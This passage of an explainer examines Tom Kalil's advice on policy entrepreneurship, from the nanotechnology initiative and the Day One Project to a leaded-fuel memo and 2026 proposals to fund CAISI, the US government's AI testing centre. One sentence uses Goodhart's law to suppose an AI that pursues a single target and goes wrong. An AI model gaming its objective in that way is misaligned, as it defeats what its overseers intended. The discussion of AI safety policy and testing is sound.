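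Sometimes the White House agreed that part of the government would concentrate on three things, and anyone who wanted a fourth had to take it up with the President's chief of staff. The longer Kalil worked in government, the earlier he asked who would carry a policy out. If no one could, he thought he should either drop the idea or make sure the government recruited people who could.

He also asked what would happen the day after everyone in the administration walked out of the door. Many of Obama's climate and energy policies did badly on this test, because the next administration told agencies to reverse them. The nanotechnology initiative, which Clinton announced at Caltech on January 21, 2000, did well. Clinton asked Congress to raise annual funding from $270 million to $495 million, and Congress provided $422 million. By 2005, under President George W. Bush, funding had passed $1 billion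 a year, and Roco (2007), in *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, counted 25 departments and agencies in the programme. According to the White House's *The NNI at 10*, former science advisers to Clinton and Bush joined Obama's at a tenth-anniversary meeting, and all three praised the initiative's impact.

Congress also wrote the initiative into law under Bush, but Kalil didn't think this did much to explain why it lasted. He told Karoub he was stunned by how often journalists reported that Congress had allocated $3.7 billion, when it had only authorised the spending. Authorisation gives a programme some stability, but Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Lane and Kalil wrote that the law's main practical effect so far had been more reviews and reports, and they worried that funding had stopped growing. The programme seems to have lasted mostly because civil servants believed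 in it and nobody told them to stop.

Kalil's figures for total spending on the National Nanotechnology Initiative need dates. The Congressional Research Service, in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), put the total at about $20.9 billion for fiscal years 2001 to 2015. Kalil said $23 billion in April 2019 and $38 billion in February 2023, and Hear This Idea later used $40 billion. The 2019 figure was probably out of date when Kalil gave it, because a rise of $15 billion in under four years would take almost $4 billion a year, and Obama requested only $1.5 billion in 2015. These totals also include some research that would have happened anyway, since agencies were spending $270 million a year before the initiative began.

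### When somebody is on the other side

Nanotechnology was an easy case in several ways. Industry and researchers supported it, and so did Newt Gingrich, the former Republican Speaker of the House. There was no organised opposition at the time, although Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* in April 2000 that such technologies might destroy the biosphere. Kalil also told Karoub that he had been lucky. The government had budget surpluses, Clinton and Gore liked science, and the information technology sector made up 8 percent of the economy but produced a third of its growth. That made it easy to argue that research brings economic returns.

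This luck came partly from how Kalil chose his ideas. He weighs how much good an idea could do against its chance of success, and he likes the baseball advice to hit the ball where the fielders aren't. That approach makes sense for someone with many ideas to choose from, but it's less helpful to someone whose issue already has powerful opponents.

The 1996 Telecommunications Act was that sort of issue. The industry was divided, so any policy had to be a deal that reflected the companies' various interests. Drafting someone's email doesn't resolve such a disagreement. Officials can escalate a dispute within the executive branch to the Cabinet and finally to the President, who decides, but no one has that role when the fight is among companies and their allies in Congress.

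The Brookings review covers several tactics that political scientists have studied for such fights. Policy entrepreneurs can move an issue to a friendlier forum, for example from Congress to the courts. They can develop a proposal in a small group that excludes opponents, or advance it in pieces so that decision-makers commit to each one before seeing its full scope. These methods may work, but the last two are hard to reconcile with Kalil's advice to have critics review an idea and not to surprise people.

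A related objection came from the LessWrong commenter who doubted that 15 minutes of the President's attention could achieve anything difficult. The commenter asked how a press conference and an executive order could coordinate organisations against their own habits. Kalil would agree with much of this. He accepts that companies won't act against their shareholders' interests without a law, and he spent years learning that issuing an executive order doesn't ensure it is carried out. NetDay shows that people will do something new when it takes each of them a day. But if powerful people would lose a lot from the change, asking won't be enough, and passing a law over their objections brings back the problem Kalil saw with telecommunications.

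### How good is the evidence?

Most of these stories come from Kalil or his colleagues, and most are about successes. An exception is the flat panel display programme, which gets a few sentences in the 2019 interview. It is a useful case because its supporters got the government to spend the money and were still disappointed with the result. Kalil concluded that re-entering a market the country had already lost might take more money than the United States was willing to spend, and he came to prefer fields such as flexible electronics, where no country had a clear lead.

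The government's adoption of the nanotechnology initiative doesn't show that it was beneficial either. Kalil cites a study that put revenue from products using nanotechnology at $67 billion to $83 billion in 2022, and thinks this shows that the federal investment was worth it. But revenue includes the cost of making the products, and companies and other governments also paid for research. To show the initiative's effect, the study would have to estimate what the products would have looked like without it. Kalil says that with hindsight he would have done some things differently.

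Research on policy entrepreneurs supports parts of his advice. The Brookings review cites work by Thomas Birkland, who found in 1998 that a crisis doesn't automatically open a policy window. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use it, as Wattendorf and Kalil were with Ebola. The review also describes a 2016 framework by Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis, who judge entrepreneurs by their persistence, access to powerful people and skill at building coalitions. They expect proposals to do better when they are technically feasible, affordable and free of much organised opposition. These are propositions for researchers to test, however, and they don't measure how much a drafted memo or another ally improves the odds.

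To estimate that, researchers would need to compare proposals that succeeded with similar ones that failed, and record what the people behind each did. Kalil's own career could supply some of the failures. He kept many projects going at once so that when one got stuck he could work on another, but the interviews cover the projects that stayed stuck in much less detail.

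## How the advice has been used in emerging-technology and AI policy

In 2019, when AI policy was a new field and 80,000 Hours was trying to steer people into it, Wiblin asked Kalil what he would tell them. Besides his usual advice to name something a government should start doing, Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that newcomers needed detailed knowledge of current policy and of what different institutions can do. They would also need people in the policy process who shared at least some of their values and their view of the facts, including some who inform decisions, some who make them and some who carry them out.

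The Oval Office test assumes a President who is already willing to pick up the phone, so it leaves out the need for allies. Kalil addressed that need by suggesting that people who care about an issue work out which government positions matter most for it, who would be good in them, and how to improve those candidates' chances of getting the jobs. He also suggested asking people already working on a problem which skills they lacked, rather than waiting to learn this from a failure like healthcare.gov.

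### "No regrets" and other first requests

Many of the podcast's listeners came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good and takes a strong interest in risks of human extinction. Wiblin told Kalil that people in the movement could think of policies but found it hard to predict their effects. They often held back because they worried that an idea would backfire.

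Kalil recommended starting with "no regrets" proposals, a term he took from climate policy, where his example was cutting fossil fuel subsidies. For AI, he suggested training more people who understand both AI and policy, and he found it hard to imagine how that could be bad.

"No regrets" is a little too strong, because people with that training can also argue for bad policies, and the money has other uses. But a government can close a disappointing training programme fairly easily, whereas a badly designed law on AI companies could do harm for years before Congress fixed it.

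Kalil also described a bigger request, in which a critical mass of AI researchers would ask the government to double its spending on AI safety and would set out the research directions and the cost. Not every researcher would need to sign. Kalil thought expert opinion plus a champion inside government could make a significant difference, provided the request didn't cost tens of billions of dollars or clash badly with other things people value.

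He expected the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself to seem abstract to officials, and agreed with Wiblin that it helps to start from problems they can already see. As an example of Goodhart's law, he said that Britain's National Health Service judged hospitals on waiting times, and patients ended up being driven around in ambulances for longer. An AI that pursues a single target could go wrong in a similar way.

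Kalil didn't share all of his audience's priorities. He said he would prefer to build public support for tackling climate change and antibiotic resistance, which are already doing damage, before trying to organise a movement around unlikely catastrophes.

### Who took up the advice

80,000 Hours published the interview alongside an offer of free coaching for Americans interested in AI policy, and said it had already helped dozens of people move into policy careers. Kalil's advice therefore reached a relevant audience, but this doesn't show how many of them used it.

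The Federation of American Scientists has closer ties to Kalil. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, he says he writes his column for the federation partly to share what he has learned about policy entrepreneurship. Daniel Correa, now the federation's chief executive, founded its Day One Project in 2019 to collect 100 science and technology proposals for whoever won the 2020 presidential election. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, Kalil and Garg spoke at the launch, and Schmidt Futures, where they then worked, was one of more than 20 philanthropic funders.

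The project's memo format looks a lot like Kalil's tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Turning big ideas into real-world impact* asks applicants to identify the decision-maker for their idea and the specific steps that person would take. They must also explain why now is the right moment and what would become possible if the idea succeeded. A memo's purpose must be to help someone act, "not merely to identify a problem or raise situational awareness". But people wrote memos this way long before Kalil did, so he may have had less influence on the format than on the organisation.

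Training usually takes a few hours a week for 4 to 12 weeks. Correa (2024), in *Renewing the Call for Bold Policy Ideas*, counted 183 participants and 132 memos since the first batch. He cites a memo in which Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling argued for ARPA-H, a health research agency modelled on DARPA, which the government has since launched with over $2.5 billion. Erica Goldman, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports a total of more than 300 memos, of which "some have become policy". Neither gives the number that became policy, so it's hard to know how likely a typical author is to succeed.

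Kalil's influence is easiest to document at Statecraft, a newsletter that interviews people about how they got things done in government. Its editor, Santi Ruiz, writes that Kalil gave him the idea in 2023 by suggesting exit interviews with officials as soon as they were free to speak. On its first anniversary, Statecraft had instead thanked a friend named Parth. The accounts could both be true, since Garg organises a network of policy entrepreneurs with a colleague called Parth, and a group of nearly the same name supported the newsletter when it began.

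The interviews bring out practical knowledge that would otherwise go unrecorded. Ruiz found, for instance, that some agencies can buy things more flexibly under what is called Other Transaction Authority, and that many officials who could use it don't know they have it. But he also found that people who hope to return to government are guarded, and that some of those who demand control over the final text cut the best parts. The published interviews are therefore somewhat less candid than what Ruiz heard.

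The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people who understand AI and other emerging technologies and places them in think tanks or, for up to two years, in government. This is similar to Kalil's "no regrets" example, but such fellowships were already common in Washington, so Horizon's founders could have had the idea without his advice.

Horizon uses the writings of Kalil's current organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy. In *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon told Schneider about a tech entrepreneur who was considering public service. Horizon sent him Renaissance Philanthropy's material on policy entrepreneurship, and he couldn't see why anyone needed a term for choosing an outcome and working backwards, since that was how people run a business. Three months after moving to Washington, he told Zwetsloot that he understood why, because he kept meeting people who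 had a portfolio of topics but no outcome in mind.

In the same conversation, Garg also described what other offices want. Kalil had taught him that White House speechwriters don't like policy staff editing their words but welcome striking facts. Garg kept lists of these facts, and speechwriters would email him for more before the State of the Union. With the communications team, he would start with the photograph, such as the President in front of a massive wind turbine, and then explain the policy. He also learned over coffee with a budget examiner that work on the next budget starts in the spring, so anyone who first approaches them in November is late.

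Zwetsloot warned that different people arriving in Washington need opposite advice. Some are so sure of their idea that they expect everyone to agree once they've explained it, and they need to learn patience and how the system works. Others wait to be assigned tasks and can spend two years answering requests without changing anything. Kalil's magic laptop thought experiment would help the second group a lot, but it might only make the first group more sure of themselves.

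### An outsider's memo on leaded fuel

The Day One Project's best-known outsider is Lauren Shum, an engineer who wrote about lead from small planes. Piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded petrol, decades after the United States banned it for cars, and are the country's largest source of lead emissions. Shum (2021), in *Support Electrification at Regional Airports to Preserve Competitiveness & Improve Health Outcomes*, mostly discusses chargers, electric aircraft and fees on flights. In one short passage, she asks the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to issue an endangerment finding, a formal judgment that a pollutant threatens public health or welfare. She also asks for an executive order and a ban on most leaded aviation fuel after 2030.

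Goldman writes that Shum took the memo to meetings with EPA officials and others, and that the agency finalised the finding in October 2023. This account makes it sound as though the government acted on an engineer's memo.

But the campaign was much older than the memo. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, first petitioned EPA for a finding in 2006 and sued the agency in 2012. EPA's *Finding That Lead Emissions From Aircraft Engines* (2023) lists the petitions the agency was answering, from 2006, 2012, 2014 and 2021, and doesn't include Shum's memo. A coalition of environmental and health groups, a California county and a Wisconsin town filed the last petition in October 2021, four months after Shum published. EPA replied the following January, promising to develop a proposal. It published the proposal in October 2022 and received more than 53,000 comments.

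Correa claims, more carefully than Goldman, that groundwork "laid in part" by the memo helped bring about the finding. That could be right, since Shum's meetings may have given officials technical arguments or some reassurance that they had support. But others had been asking for the same thing for 15 years, and one group had gone to court over it, so the agency would probably have acted without her.

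Shum's request was still reasonable. She chose an action that the agency could take under existing law, when other groups were also pushing for it. Kalil would call that finding allies, and it's often the best thing an outsider can do, even though it makes it hard to tell how much credit each group deserves.

She overstated what the finding would achieve when she described it in her memo as "banning leaded fuels". It only obliges EPA to propose emission standards and the Federal Aviation Administration to regulate the fuel. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) describes federal programmes that aim to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030. Children near small airports won't benefit from the finding until rules or new fuels reduce the lead.

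### The objection that nobody had a plan

Shum could ask for a finding because scientists had understood lead poisoning for decades. People worried about advanced AI had no comparable understanding. The LessWrong writer who thought a meeting with the President would be wasted argued that people knew too little about how transformative AI would be built, or what it would do to the world, to recommend any policy. The field had no research projects waiting for money and no agreement for governments to sign. Some people in the field could bring the heads of AI companies together, but they had no joint action to propose.

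A lack of understanding among experts would be harder to address than the vagueness of Kalil's visitors, because a more specific request could then make things worse. One writer thought that a person could gain real influence in government within four to eight years, but that dealing with the White House wouldn't be much use until researchers understood the problem better.

Still, in the interview that prompted the post, Kalil had already suggested asking for training in both AI and policy and for safety research funding. Neither request depends on a theory of how advanced AI will arrive, and safety research is partly a way of getting a clearer picture of that. To turn the funding idea into a proper request, somebody would have had to list the research directions, find an agency that could fund them and work out the cost. A few researchers could have started on this in 2019. Waiting until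 the field understood AI before learning how budgets work would have delayed both.

The objection does hold for the hardest part of the problem, which is planning what companies and governments should do about a dangerous system. More researchers and better-informed officials don't amount to such a plan, and nobody could have given the President one in 2019, however well they knew the budget process.

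### Funding the government's AI testing centre

By 2026 there were many specific requests, several of them about the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce office that tests the most advanced AI models. CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, the think tank that publishes Statecraft, released a report on the resources CAISI needs. The institute argues that important questions about AI go unanswered because nobody has the resources to answer them. It argues that the market won't provide those resources, so the government needs a team with the mandate, access and technical skill to answer the questions. The administration's AI Action Plan had already given CAISI that responsibility, so the institute listed the tasks in the plan, estimated the resources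 they would require, and suggested ways for Congress and the executive branch to provide those resources.

Kalil recommends this kind of preparation, and it makes agreement easier because officials only have to pay for a mission they have already announced, not accept a new one. The institute has ties to Kalil's professional circle, and Institute for Progress' *Dan Correa* lists the federation's chief executive as a member of its board. But a good budget analyst who had never heard of Kalil might well have done the same preparation.

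Phrased for the magic laptop test, the request is roughly that Congress give CAISI a permanent basis in law and around $100 million a year, so that the government can quickly find out what new models can do and what risks they pose. If the President offered to make calls, the first could go to the director of the Office of Management and Budget, to put the money in the budget request, and others to the members of Congress who control appropriations.

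Proposals for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) differ in how much they would cost. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported in mid-2026 on a bipartisan bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law. Obernolte thought the centre needed far more funding than his bill provides. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with specialised staff and its own high-security computing facilities.

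| Funding for CAISI | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Received in each of fiscal years 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| Obernolte's view of what it needs | Close to $100 million |
| CAISI+, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes it | $67 million to $155 million, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up |

All of these are well below the tens of billions that Kalil thought would doom an AI safety request, but they're large for an office used to $10 million. If the setup money for CAISI+ came all at once, even the cheapest version would cost $222 million in its first year. Kalil prefers to raise funding as evidence improves, which would suggest starting with the tasks that CAISI can staff soonest.

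The weakest part of the case for a larger budget is that officials may not use the extra tests it would pay for. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when it delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but by Transformer's account, it resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, Cabinet members and business leaders.

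Even with ten times the money, CAISI could write reports that nobody has to act on. A better request might also name a decision that its tests must inform, such as by requiring the Commerce Secretary to get an evaluation before restricting or clearing a model. More money also wouldn't guarantee access to unreleased models or determine what the government should do when one turns out to be dangerous. The field had no plan for that in 2019 and still doesn't have one.

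The House science committee unanimously advanced Obernolte's bill, though at $20 million a year. If it passes, appropriators will still have to provide the money, as they did for nanotechnology.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made a less demanding request on June 30. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, who runs OSTP. Budd wants CAISI to resume publishing its findings and evaluations of frontier models, which he argues would help America keep its competitive edge. The request names two officials and one action, and could be made in a phone call. But neither official runs CAISI, so they would have to persuade the Commerce Department.
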